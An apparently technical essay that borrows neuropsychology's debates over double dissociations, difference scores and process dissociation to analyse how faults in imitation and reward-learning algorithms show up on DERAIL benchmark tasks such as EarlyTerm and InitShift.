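The control task looked decisive because the tests in the example were perfect. If each test instead gives the wrong result 10% of the time, whether by failing a sound learner or passing a faulty one, the probability that A is faulty after a failed task and a passed control is only 0.45. It rises to 0.63 with a 5% error rate and 0.90 with a 1% error rate. Real faults in A are fairly rare, so occasional false results can produce the same pattern about as often as real faults do. This happens when the first task fails a sound learner, or when the control passes a learner with a fault in B or C.

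Repeating the tests reduces some errors. If the engineer runs each test three times and takes the majority result, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and the probability that A is faulty rises to 0.76. But this assumes that the errors are independent. Using 15 seeds, as DERAIL does, reduces errors caused by an unlucky start, but not those caused by an unsuitable default setting, since every seed uses it.

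Psychologists have found the same trouble with difference scores, the usual way of using a control. According to *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control*, experimenters have dealt with task impurity by subtracting the score in one condition from the score in another. In the arrow flanker task, a person reports which way a central arrow points. The arrow has plain dashes on either side in one condition and arrows pointing the opposite way in the other. Both conditions require the person to see the arrow, decide and press a key, so the extra time in the second condition should measure inhibition alone.

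The subtraction also removes most of the real differences between people, while the random errors of both conditions remain. If two conditions have the same variance and the same reliability $\rho$ (the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error), and their scores correlate at $r$, the reliability of the difference is

$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}.$$

With $\rho = 0.98$ and $r = 0.95$, the difference between two nearly perfect measurements has a reliability of only 0.6. Löffler and colleagues found similar drops in their three inhibition tasks. The raw response times had reliabilities of 0.98 or 0.99, but the differences had reliabilities of 0.77, 0.66 and 0.28. They also cite a review of 406 measures in which difference scores for inhibition had an average reliability of 0.63.

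Unreliable scores also make it harder to compare two tasks. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) point out in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* that noise weakens the correlation between the tasks, which makes it more likely that someone will appear good at one and bad at the other by chance.

Subtraction also assumes that the extra demand adds to the others. If one person takes 400 milliseconds with dashes and 450 with opposing arrows, a second person who is 50% slower at everything takes 600 and 675. The second person's difference is 75 milliseconds instead of 50, which looks like weaker inhibition even though the two people differ only in general speed. Löffler and colleagues raise this objection too, citing a model of response times in which mental processes interact instead of adding up.

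### Setting two processes against each other

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define a pair of tasks as process-pure if performance on each depends on only one process and the two processes differ. Moscovitch (1994) cites Jacoby (1991) for the view that no memory test is likely to be process-pure, but adds that some tests depend mainly on one kind of process. McCabe, Roediger and Karpicke (2010), in *Automatic processing influences free recall*, found that automatic processes contribute even to free recall, in which people list whatever they can remember. Until then, psychologists had often treated free recall as a pure measure of conscious recollection.

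Jacoby's process-dissociation procedure is meant for tasks that measure more than one process. It changes the instructions so that one process helps in one condition and hinders in the other. *Unconscious Perception* (Debner and Jacoby, 1994) applied it to words flashed briefly on a screen. After each flash, a person saw the first letters of a word and had to complete it. Someone who completes "ela" as "elastic" after that word was flashed may have seen it consciously, or the flash may just have made it come to mind more easily.

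In the inclusion condition, the person was to use the flashed word if possible. In the exclusion condition, the person was to avoid it and give another word. Let $C$ be the probability of seeing the word consciously and $U$ the probability that it comes to mind without conscious perception. If the two are independent, the probabilities of answering with the flashed word are

$$I = C + U(1 - C), \qquad E = U(1 - C).$$

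Subtracting gives $C = I - E$, and then $U = E/(1 - C)$. If people gave the flashed word 60% of the time under inclusion and 20% under exclusion, $C$ would be 0.4 and $U$ about 0.33. Some of $U$ is the chance of thinking of the word without the flash, which has to be subtracted separately. Debner and Jacoby divided people's attention in three of the four experiments, which lowered $C$ but left $U$ unchanged.

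They admit that using equations that assume independence to show that the processes are independent has "an air of circularity". They defend this by saying that they chose manipulations that researchers had other reasons to expect would affect only one process. That is reasonable, but the estimates can still be wrong if the processes aren't independent. Suppose $C$ is 0.4 and $U$ is really 0.5, but the words people consciously see are more likely to come to mind anyway (80%) than the words they don't (30%). Exclusion then gives $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, and the formula gives an estimate for $U$ of $0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3$. If a distraction eliminated conscious perception and did nothing else, the estimate would rise to the correct 0.5, and a researcher would wrongly report that the unconscious process had changed.

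Later experiments cast doubt on these assumptions. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* (Dodson and Johnson, 1996) found that estimates of familiarity, which the method treats as automatic, depended on whether people could give the test their full attention. *Level of processing and the process-dissociation procedure* (2002) reports two failed attempts to reproduce an earlier finding that the automatic estimate stays the same however deeply people process words during study. The discrepancy arose only partly because people excluded so many deeply processed words that scores approached zero.

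Jacoby (1998) tested the assumptions himself in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory*. The automatic estimate stayed fairly constant when conditions encouraged people to retrieve words directly, but not when conditions encouraged them to think of any suitable word and then check whether they recognised it. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the method works only if people approach the task in the expected way. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, credits the procedure with making it possible to quantify conscious and unconscious contributions, but notes that its strong assumptions have been controversial.

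The EarlyTerm pair applies the same plan to reward learners. Termination bias helps in one version and hurts in the other, while a generally better learner should do better in both. The plan is useful even without the algebra, which would require knowing how the bias combines with everything else the learner does.

### NoisyObs

NoisyObs is supposed to measure robustness to irrelevant inputs, so adding more of them should lower the score. Freire and colleagues tested the preference learner with 5 to 500 noise inputs on a 7 × 7 grid, with 24 seeds and 3 million steps per run. Its average return was higher with 50 noise inputs than with either 5 or 500.

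Two opposing effects could produce this peak. As the noise increased, the best runs got worse, but the runs also differed less from one another. To use invented numbers, if half of the runs score 0.9 and half 0.1 with little noise, all score 0.6 with moderate noise, and all score 0.3 with heavy noise, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then falls to 0.3.

Freire and colleagues suspect that the bad runs with little noise come partly from poor exploration, which leaves the learner with too few varied clips. They blamed the same problem for the low scores on Branching. Noisy inputs may ease it, presumably because a policy that still responds to them acts differently on different visits to the same cell. All three of their changes to vary the queries also improved the learner's scores on NoisyObs, which fits this account. Still, they call the explanation a conjecture, and measuring how random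 the policies were at each noise level would have tested it more directly.

Subtracting scores to measure the effect of noise would be badly misleading here. An engineer who used the version with 5 noise inputs as the control and the version with 50 as the test would find that adding noise appeared to improve performance. The extra inputs make the reward harder to learn, but they also change which clips the learner gets to learn from, so their effects don't add up in the way a difference score requires.

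A low score on NoisyObs can also come from a weakness that isn't specific to noise. One of the three GAIL implementations did much worse on this task than the other two, but it also trailed them on Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal, which add no noise to the observations. Someone who had run only NoisyObs might have looked for a problem with irrelevant inputs.

### LargestSum

In LargestSum, the learner sees 50 random numbers and must choose which half of the list has the larger sum. Freire and colleagues included it to test how algorithms cope with high-dimensional inputs. Most learners fell short of expert performance, but behavioural cloning matched it, so a network trained on labelled examples can handle 50 inputs. The researchers suggest that scaling methods like GAIL and AIRL to high-dimensional tasks may be a fruitful direction for research.

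The versions of AIRL and the preference learner whose rewards depend only on the state did poorly. Freire and colleagues attribute this to the form of the reward, so high dimensionality is the wrong diagnosis for these learners. The true reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and the episode ends after one answer. The state is a list of numbers that stays the same whichever answer the learner chooses, so a reward $r(s)$ gives both answers the same value and the policy can only guess.

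This argument doesn't depend on the length of the list. A learner with a state-only reward would have the same problem comparing just two numbers, so the shorter task would make a good control. Failure on the shorter task would suggest a problem with the form of the reward or some other basic fault. If the score instead started high and fell as the list grew, that would suggest a problem with dimensionality.

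Dimensionality is a more plausible cause among learners whose rewards can depend on the action. But two of the repairs tried on Branching also raised the preference learner's score here without shortening the list, so at least some of the original shortfall came from the choice of queries.

### InitShift

The calculation with A, B and C assumed that one of the learner's components caused the failure. In InitShift, the demonstrations lack the information the learner needs, so the learner would fail even if every component worked as intended.

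The environment is a small tree. From state 0, action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 leads to state 2. Each of these branches leads to two end states:

| From | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | State 3 (reward +1) | State 4 (reward −1) |
| State 2 | State 5 (reward −1) | State 6 (reward +2) |

The expert starts in state 0 and takes action 1 twice to collect the reward of 2. The learner starts in state 1, where it should take action 0. The expert never visits states 1, 3 or 4, so the demonstrations don't show which of the two end states, 3 or 4, is better. A reward that swapped the values of those two states would produce the same demonstrations. More demonstrations wouldn't help if the expert always started in state 0.

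A learner with no information might be expected to do about as well as chance. If it takes action 1 with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$(1 - p)(1) + p(-1) = 1 - 2p,$$

which is 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best one, so the normalised score is also $1 - 2p$. Freire and colleagues found that learners with state-only rewards did come close to the random policy, but those that learned state-action rewards from the demonstrations did worse.

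The difference arises because every demonstrated step uses action 1, so a reward that takes the action as an input can fit the demonstrations by giving action 1 a higher value everywhere. That preference carries over to state 1, where it raises $p$ above one half and makes the score negative, down to −1 if the learner always takes action 1. A state-only reward doesn't take the action as an input, and its values for the unvisited states 3 and 4 depend largely on how it was initialised, so the learner is about equally likely to prefer either state.

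Only the preference learner solved InitShift. Its clips come from its own behaviour, which starts in state 1, so it can compare an episode that ends in state 3 with one that ends in state 4. The other learners did not receive this information, so the result is not evidence that the preference learner's reward model or policy optimiser is better than theirs. Giving the others a few expert demonstrations that start in state 1 would be a fairer test of their components.

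InitShift also does not show that state-only rewards generalise better. If the rewards of states 3 and 4 were swapped, the same preference for action 1 would lead the learners with state-action rewards to the better end state, and they would score well above chance without knowing anything more about the task.

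## Does a double dissociation reveal separate components?

A double dissociation needs two systems, one that does well on task 1 and badly on task 2, and another that does the reverse. DERAIL contains an unusually clean example, in which implementations of the same algorithm show this reversal on the two EarlyTerm tasks. Neuropsychologists have argued for about 70 years over what one can infer about a system's parts from such a reversal, and most of their argument applies to reward learners too.

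### Teuber's argument

Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked what would show that this area serves vision in particular. Finding a patient who fails a visual test but passes a similar test of touch isn't enough, because the visual ability may be easier to disrupt.

Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, connects this worry to Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its memory of a complex maze, but destroying as much as 50% did not affect its memory of a simpler one. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one, but nobody would conclude that rats have separate systems for easy and difficult mazes.

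Teuber proposed looking for another patient, with damage in a different place, who passes the visual test but fails the test of touch. If vision were just the more fragile ability, no patient should lose touch and keep vision. Teuber called the combination of both patients' results "what is needed for conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, although he later defended the argument as valuable in practice.

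Cognitive neuropsychology, which developed in the 1960s, uses brain injuries to study the mind rather than the brain. Its practitioners dropped Teuber's condition about where the damage is and used double dissociations to argue for separate mental components, wherever they are in the brain. They assume that the mind is modular, with parts that work, and can fail, somewhat independently. They also assume that damage can weaken or remove components but not add new ones, and that all healthy people have the same components.

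Two memory patients show how the argument works. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits in order, a test of short-term memory, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. The leading theory at the time, that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, could easily explain this. HM could have lost only the extra machinery that long-term memory needs.

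The same theory implied that nobody could have poor short-term memory and normal long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, had this combination. When he heard two digits, he could repeat only the first, but he learned pairs of items as well as other people did. Tim Shallice, who later studied KF with Elizabeth Warrington, at first told her that such a case was theoretically impossible.

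KF's case alone counted against the old theory, because it could not have occurred under that theory. HM's case rules out the explanation that short-term memory tests are simply harder. Together, the cases favour a theory in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken words. But the two kinds of memory could still share many processes, such as hearing and attention.

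### How one resource can imitate two components

Shallice's example of a misleading single dissociation is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This need not mean that separate systems handle the two kinds of word, since rare words are harder to read. He called this a resource artefact, meaning that both tasks depend on the same resource but to different degrees.

One resource can also produce something that looks like a double dissociation. In the invented scores below, task 1 tolerates moderate damage and then collapses, while the score on task 2 falls in proportion to the damage:

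| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (70% of the resource left) | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B (30% of the resource left) | 10 | 30 |

Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does better on task 2 than on task 1. Davies calls this pattern DD1, and it contrasts each patient's own scores on the two tasks. But A scores higher than B on both tasks, so A may just have the milder injury.

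In the pattern that Davies calls DD2, A does significantly better than B on task 1 and significantly worse on task 2. A single resource cannot produce this pattern if having more of it never lowers a score. A's better score on task 1 would mean that A has more of the resource, and then A could not do worse on task 2. For the table to show DD2, B would need to score above 70 on task 2.

Researchers often require instead that each patient's good score be in the normal range and each bad score below it. That helps but doesn't quite replace DD2. If normal scores start at 70, A could score 69 on task 2 and B 71, a difference that might come from measurement error alone.

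The distinction matters for a suite like DERAIL, where readers may try to identify an algorithm's weak spots by looking only at its own scores. Two copies of the same learner could easily have different weak spots because one was trained for longer. Only comparing their scores on each task would show that one copy was just behind the other.

DD2 rules out a single shared resource, but it does not show that either task has a component of its own. *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Glymour, 1994) gives an example in which naming either a rectangle or an oval requires the same two modules in sequence. The first module handles rectangles more easily, and the second handles ovals more easily. Partial damage to the first can then leave someone able to name only rectangles, and partial damage to the second can leave someone able to name only ovals. The two tasks show a perfect double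 dissociation even though they use the same modules.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued more generally that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They also objected that the usual method looks for changes that affect one task but not the other, although few psychologists believed that processes were so neatly separated.

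They proposed to look for a reversed association instead. The scores on two tasks must move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. Here is an invented example:

| Condition | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 40 |
| Y | 60 | 60 |
| Z | 80 | 50 |

Both scores rise from X to Y, but from Y to Z one rises and the other falls. To see why a single process can't do this, let $p$ be the strength of the process and let the two scores be $t_1 = g_1(p)$ and $t_2 = g_2(p)$. If each function is monotonic, meaning that it either never falls or never rises as $p$ increases, then

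$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = \frac{g_2'(p)}{g_1'(p)}$$

never changes sign. The scores always move together, or they always move in opposite directions.

Unlike DD2, this argument allows the process to help one task and hurt the other. But it needs at least three conditions, because two can show only one direction of movement.

Kadlec and van Rooij worked out what else a reversed association excludes. They considered a single process and several arrangements of two. The two processes may be independent, or one may depend on the other through a function $p_1 = h(p_2)$. Each task may have its own process, or the tasks may share one process or both. The answer depends on what the researcher is willing to assume about the functions:

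| Assumption | What a reversed association excludes |
|---|---|
| At most one of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is monotonic | Nothing |
| $g_1$ and $g_2$ are monotonic | A single process |
| $g_1$, $g_2$ and $h$ are monotonic | A single process; two dependent processes with one for each task |
| As above, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ in the same direction | The same two models |
| $g_1$, $g_2$ and $h$ are all monotonic in the same direction | A single process; any two dependent processes |

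None of the assumptions in the table rules out the possibility that both tasks use the same two independent processes. A reversed association can therefore be good evidence for more than one process, but it can't show that different tasks use different processes.

The table also corrects a claim by Dunn and Kirsner, who had written that only independent processes could produce a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which both processes help task 1, with $t_1 = p_1 + p_2$, but strengthening one weakens the other, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. Then

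$$t_1 = p_1 - p_1^2,$$

which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and falls after that. If task 2 uses only $p_1$, its score keeps rising. The two scores at first move together and then move apart, although only one quantity is free to vary.

The preference learner's average return on NoisyObs similarly rose and then fell as the number of noise inputs increased. Comparing those scores with scores on a second task, where more noise only lowers performance, could show a reversed association.

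Under the last assumption in the table, a reversed association isn't necessary. If more of a process never worsens performance on any task, a simple crossover between two conditions is enough to exclude a single process. DD2 relies on the same reasoning and the same condition.

### Allergies, blisters and backup strategies

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, uses everyday examples to argue against inferring separate components from a double dissociation. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Someone who knew nothing about digestion might infer that people digest the two foods with separate systems. In fact the same system digests both, apart from some subtle chemical differences, so even an extreme double dissociation can occur between tasks that rely on almost entirely the same system.

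In another example, a javelin thrower and a shot-putter both have blisters from too much practice. Each can still do the other's event, because both events use the whole hand but press hardest on different parts of it. This illustrates the same point as Glymour's diagrams of rectangles and ovals.

In Chater's last example, a double dissociation can appear even if both tasks normally use each part equally. It arises entirely because people can work around a different injury in each task. People normally stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. An injury to the right hand ruins the writing, but the person can still pick fruit with the left. An injury to the legs ruins the fruit-picking, but the person can still write sitting on a chair.

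The allergy case would be good news for an engineer, because a tiny faulty component that matters to only one task is the kind of thing they would like to find and replace. It would be a mistake to rebuild the whole digestive system instead. Backup strategies are a more serious problem, since a learner may score well in a way the task's designer didn't expect. For example, a learner with a broken reward model could pass one task by copying the expert's most common action, and fail another where copying doesn't work.

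Other systems with known parts have given similar results. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations "need not, and typically will not" reveal a system's modules. Some artificial neural networks show double dissociations without having separate modules for the two tasks.

Chater objects to treating double dissociation as a general rule for discovering components, not to using data from patients. Even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it, as KF's case was against the old theory of memory.

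### Why the sign of a reward matters

The EarlyTerm tasks test for termination bias, which in adversarial learners comes from the way they turn a discriminator's output into a reward. Let $D$ be the probability that the discriminator gives to a state-action pair being the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compare three formulas:

$$r_+ = -\log(1 - D), \qquad r_- = \log D, \qquad r_\pm = \log D - \log(1 - D).$$

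All three rank the pairs identically, giving a higher reward to those that look more like the expert's. But $r_+$ is never negative, $r_-$ is never positive, and $r_\pm$ can have either sign. When the discriminator is undecided ($D = 0.5$), they equal 0.69, −0.69 and 0. GAIL implementations commonly use $r_+$ or $r_-$, and AIRL uses $r_\pm$.

The sign matters only because episodes can differ in length. Every step after an early ending implicitly counts as zero, which is lower than any value of $r_+$ and higher than any value of $r_-$. The agent therefore has a reason to prolong the episode under $r_+$ and to end it early under $r_-$, whatever the expert did.

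Kostrikov and colleagues show that this can happen even with a perfect discriminator. In their example, which Freire and colleagues adapted into EarlyTerm, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. The best possible discriminator between these two gives $D = 1/2$ for the step from state 1 to state 2, $D = 2/3$ for the step to the goal, and $D = 0$ for the step back. With $r_+$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

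$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99(1.10) \approx 1.78,$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.69 + 0.99(0) + 0.98(0.69) + 0.97(1.10) \approx 2.44.$$

The step back gets a reward of zero, the lowest that $r_+$ allows. The detour still yields a higher return because the agent reaches state 2 twice and is rewarded each time.

A more patient agent has more to gain from looping. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. Just before the end, the agent can finish and collect the reward once more, or alternate between wrong and right actions and collect it at every second step. Looping is at least as good when

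$$\frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2} \geq 1,$$

which holds for any discount factor $\gamma$ of about 0.62 or more. Typical values are close to 1.

The bias is less obvious with $r_\pm$. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the untrained policy's behaviour from the expert's, so $D$ is low and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

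Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so it learned nothing, and used $r_+$ to train an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. The reward was the same at every step, and the agent received no demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than behavioural cloning.

Jena and colleagues tested positive and negative rewards on a grid where an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. An agent with a constant reward of −0.69 succeeded in every test episode, while an agent that trained a discriminator on expert demonstrations but used $r_+$ succeeded in 3%.

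The documentation for the software library imitation, which implements most of these learners, warns that a learner can solve some common tasks by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward", and that this can create illusory differences between implementations of the same algorithm. By default, the library therefore blocks training of GAIL, AIRL and the preference learner on tasks where episode length can vary.

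### One number behind the EarlyTerm crossover

Freire and colleagues found such a difference between their three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. This double dissociation between implementations satisfies DD2, because each side beats the other on one task.

A researcher who treated these programs like HM and KF might infer that GAIL has one component for prolonging episodes and another for ending them. But the structure of the tasks makes a simpler explanation possible. Every step of a task has the same reward, so the return depends only on the average episode length $L$. A policy that chooses at random leaves state 1 on half of its visits, which gives an average length of 3.875 steps. With Freire and colleagues' normalisation, the scores are

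$$\text{score}_+ = \frac{L - 3.875}{10 - 3.875}, \qquad \text{score}_- = \frac{3.875 - L}{3.875 - 2}.$$

For a learner that behaves the same way in both tasks, one score completely determines the other:

| Behaviour | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| Always stays as long as possible | 1.00 | −3.27 |
| Always leaves at once | −0.31 | 1.00 |
| Stays in EarlyTerm+ and leaves in EarlyTerm− | 1.00 | 1.00 |

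(Freire and colleagues recorded any score below −1 as −1 on EarlyTerm−, so that it would not dwarf the scores on other tasks.)

The implementations need to differ in only one quantity to produce the crossover. Let $b$ be the reward's offset, the constant amount it gives at every step regardless of the agent's actions. If the offset is large compared with what the learner has learned from the demonstrations, an episode of length $L$ earns about $bL$. The agent then stays for ten steps if $b$ is positive and leaves after two if $b$ is negative. Raising $b$ therefore improves the score on EarlyTerm+ and lowers it on EarlyTerm−.

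DD2 rules out a single resource only on the assumption that more of the resource never lowers performance. An offset violates this assumption because, in Kadlec and van Rooij's terms, $g_1$ rises and $g_2$ falls as the offset increases. A single process can therefore easily produce the crossover.

The crossover is still good evidence of termination bias, even though it is no evidence of separate components. Poor learning in general would lower both scores, but each implementation reached the expert's level on one task. The bad scores were also worse than random. A policy optimiser that had learned nothing would have stayed near zero on both tasks, whereas these agents had learned to do the wrong thing.

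It doesn't tell an engineer exactly what to repair, however. If the agent received a reward $a$ for every step that it missed by leaving early, its total would be

$$bL + a(10 - L) = 10a + (b - a)L.$$

Only the difference $b - a$ affects what the agent should do. The engineer could blame either the reward function's offset or the zero that follows the end of the episode, and the two EarlyTerm scores would be the same.

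Researchers have tried both repairs. Kostrikov and colleagues changed $a$ by adding an absorbing state, where the agent stays after an episode ends, and learning its reward. Jena and colleagues kept the zero and used $r_\pm$ with GAIL so that rewards during the episode could have either sign. They compared the two repairs on a grid with four doors, where opening any door ends the episode but only the red one counts as success. Their version of the absorbing-state method succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as choosing a door at random, and $r_\pm$ succeeded 97%.

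Jena and colleagues' explanation is that the absorbing state is the same however the episode ends, so the agent can collect its reward by opening the wrong door. EarlyTerm could not have revealed this because it has only one exit. But the expert's goal in all five of their grid tasks was to end the episode, so these tasks were a poor test of whether $r_\pm$ still makes agents leave too early when they should stay. EarlyTerm+ would test that directly.

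### Adding the preference learner

The preference learner also did badly on the EarlyTerm pair, but for a different reason. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested compares clips of equal length. Every five-step clip has a true total reward of 5 in EarlyTerm+ and −5 in EarlyTerm−. All the comparisons are ties, so the learner gets no information about whether to stay or leave.

Comparing whole episodes would have solved the problem. In EarlyTerm+, a ten-step episode totals 10 and a two-step episode totals 2, so the longer one would be preferred almost every time under Christiano and colleagues' formula. The fault is therefore in the choice of queries. With uninformative queries, the predicted reward stays close to its random starting values, and some runs reach the expert's level by luck while others do no better than random.

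The preference learner's scores do not turn the crossover into a reversed association, even though its fault is different from GAIL's. If half of its runs always stayed and half always left at once, its average scores would be about 0.35 on EarlyTerm+ and −1.13 on EarlyTerm− (or 0 if scores below −1 count as −1). On both tasks, these averages lie between those of the two kinds of GAIL, so the preference learner does worse than either kind on one task and better on the other.

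More precise scores wouldn't change this. A GAIL implementation that always stays gets the highest possible score on EarlyTerm+ and the lowest possible on EarlyTerm−, so no other learner can score higher than it on both tasks or lower on both. The same is true of an implementation that always leaves. Two different faults can therefore produce scores that look like different degrees of the same fault. The spread between runs gives a better clue, because a fixed offset should shift every run's scores in the same direction.

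A reversed association does appear if the comparison includes a learner that does well on both tasks. If PPO came close to the expert here, as it usually did with the true reward, it beat the preference learner on both tasks, while each of the two kinds of GAIL beat the other on one task. According to Kadlec and van Rooij's table, a single process could not explain all four sets of scores if each score is a monotonic function of that process.

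The two quantities here are the offset and how much the reward reflects the task at all. Both affect both tasks, and a reversed association can never rule out this arrangement. The result therefore does not reveal a separate component for each task.

Comparing such different programs is also a problem. Neuropsychologists assume that their patients had the same mental components before their injuries, so that differences between patients come from the damage. That assumption is roughly reasonable for implementations of GAIL, but PPO doesn't learn a reward at all, and the preference learner uses a different kind of data. A reversed association among these programs mostly confirms that they differ in several ways, which is obvious from their design. It would be more useful to take one GAIL implementation, add different constants to its reward, and separately replace some of its demonstrations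 with random behaviour. The constants should move the two scores in opposite directions, and the bad demonstrations should lower both.

### Glymour's doubt and Davies's reply

Glymour asked whether any method could recover the mind's architecture from patterns of lost abilities. He imagined a researcher who sees an endless series of patients and keeps guessing which of several diagrams of the mind is correct. The researcher succeeds by eventually settling on the right diagram, even without knowing when that has happened. Glymour first simplified the problem by assuming that damage destroys a part completely and that every possible combination of damage appears sooner or later.

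Under these assumptions, the data can be quite informative. Suppose a person can say or write down a word after either hearing or reading it, which makes four abilities. In one possible diagram, all four depend on a single module between the two inputs and the two outputs. A patient who can still say words they hear and write down words they read must then have both inputs, both outputs and the module intact, so the other two abilities should be intact as well. If they aren't, the diagram is wrong. Glymour showed that a simple method solves the problem for a set of six diagrams like this, which is to choose the diagram that permits all the patterns seen so far and as few others as possible.

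Some diagrams remain indistinguishable even then, such as one module and two modules in a row that do the same job. Glymour showed that if damage can be partial, researchers can no longer tell any of his six diagrams apart unless they know which abilities demand more of each module. If one of the four abilities demands more of the central module than the others do, mild damage may remove that ability alone. The single-module diagram then allows a pattern that counted against it when damage had to be complete. Glymour called identifying the modules without knowing these demands "hopeless".

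Jeffrey Bub replied that researchers could avoid the difficulty with two restrictions. They should not count a diagram as different just because it splits one module into two in a row, and all the tasks that use a module should depend on a single resource within it. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology* argues that these restrictions are too strict. Applying a slightly stronger version of the first to a real diagram of how people read and repeat words leaves only three modules. One of them has three different jobs, so partial damage could affect one job and spare the others, which would violate the second restriction.

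Davies accepts that a double dissociation can have many explanations, but he thinks Glymour asks too much of it. Scientists in other fields don't expect one kind of evidence to identify the correct theory whatever the truth may be. They use inference to the best explanation, in which they compare the available theories by how probable they are and how much they explain. A double dissociation only has to shift the balance between theories, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the shift:

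$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid DD)}{P(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{P(DD \mid T_2)}{P(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}.$$

Here $T_1$ is a theory with one route for both tasks, $T_2$ is a theory with two routes, and $DD$ is the double dissociation.

Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. If there is one route, he puts the probability that two patients show a double dissociation at 0.001. If there are two routes, they may each occupy their own location or both spread over the whole brain, and the patients may have injuries in different locations or in the same one. Davies treats the four combinations as equally likely. The probability of a double dissociation is 0.1 when the routes are in separate places and so are the injuries, zero when the routes are separate but the injuries are in the same place, and 0.001 in the other two cases. The average is

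$$\frac{0.1 + 0 + 0.001 + 0.001}{4} = 0.0255,$$

so a double dissociation makes the two-route theory 25.5 times as likely relative to its rival as before. If the researcher also knows that the injuries are in different places, the factor rises to 50.5. Teuber's original condition was therefore worth something, provided that each route is in the same place in both patients.

If other evidence had already made the one-route theory 100 times as probable as the two-route theory, a factor of 25.5 would still leave it about four times as probable. The factor also depends on Davies's assumptions about how easily each kind of brain produces a double dissociation, and Glymour said researchers need to know something close to this. He did not think the field was pointless, and advised researchers to concentrate on making a good case about which tasks are more demanding.

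The two positions therefore disagree less than they first appear to, and the EarlyTerm crossover fits both. The scores alone could come from opposite offsets or from separate components for staying and leaving. Opposite offsets are a much better explanation because the common reward formulas for GAIL have opposite signs, and nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the separate components. An engineer can also get the knowledge Glymour wanted much more easily than a neuropsychologist can. The engineer can shrink a network or cut its training time in stages and record the score on each task, which directly measures how much each task depends on network size or training time.

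## What if the components are not separate?

Glymour and Davies disagreed about how much patterns of failure reveal, but both discussed systems whose parts can fail independently. Cognitive neuropsychologists assume modularity (the mind has somewhat independent parts), subtractivity (damage adds no new parts) and universality (all healthy people have the same parts). Davies explains that subtractivity also requires the intact parts to keep working much as before. A patient's workaround is consistent with subtractivity if it only uses intact parts in a new way. A reward learner only partly meets each assumption.

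### How well a reward learner fits

A reward learner's code is modular, so an engineer can rewrite the part that fits the reward without touching the part that trains the policy. But training makes the components' results depend on each other. In the preference learner, for example, the policy affects which queries are asked, and the answers in turn shape the policy.

In AIRL, a fault in one part can even show up in another. Its discriminator is $D = \exp f / (\exp f + \pi)$, where $f$ is the learned reward plus shaping. The best possible discriminator gives each state-action pair a $D$ equal to the expert's share of that pair's occurrences. Let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy, and let $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ be how often the expert and the current policy visit state $s$. If $f$ can take any value for each pair, solving for it gives

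$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log \frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}.$$

The term $\log \pi_E$ describes the expert, but the other term depends on the policy and is zero only if the policy visits the state exactly as often as the expert does. Suppose a faulty policy optimiser makes the agent visit some state four times as often as the expert does. For every action in that state, $f$ is then lower by log 4, or about 1.39, than it would be if the visits matched. $f$ would look odd there even though the code that learns the reward works correctly.

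Subtractivity holds if someone deletes part of a learner after training and leaves the rest alone. It fails if the flaw was there during training. Suppose one component multiplies its input by $u$ and passes the result to another, which multiplies it by $v$. Training should make the final output equal the input, so $uv$ has to be 1. If both numbers are 1 and $u$ is halved after training, the output is half of what it should be, and restoring $u$ repairs it. But if a bug holds $u$ at 0.5 throughout training, $v$ becomes 2 and the system passes every test. An engineer who later notices the bug and sets $u$ to 1 will double an output that was correct.

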